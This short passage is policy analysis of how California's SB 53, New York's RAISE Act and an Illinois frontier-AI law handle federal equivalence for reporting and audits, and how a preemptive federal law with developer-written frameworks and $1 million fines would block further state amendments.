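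SB 53 and RAISE let state officials accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule in place of state reports. Illinois will do so only if the federal rules include equivalent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Congress wouldn't have to meet that condition if it overrode the state laws outright. A federal law that let developers write their own frameworks, set $1 million fines and banned stricter state rules would stop the states from making any of these amendments.
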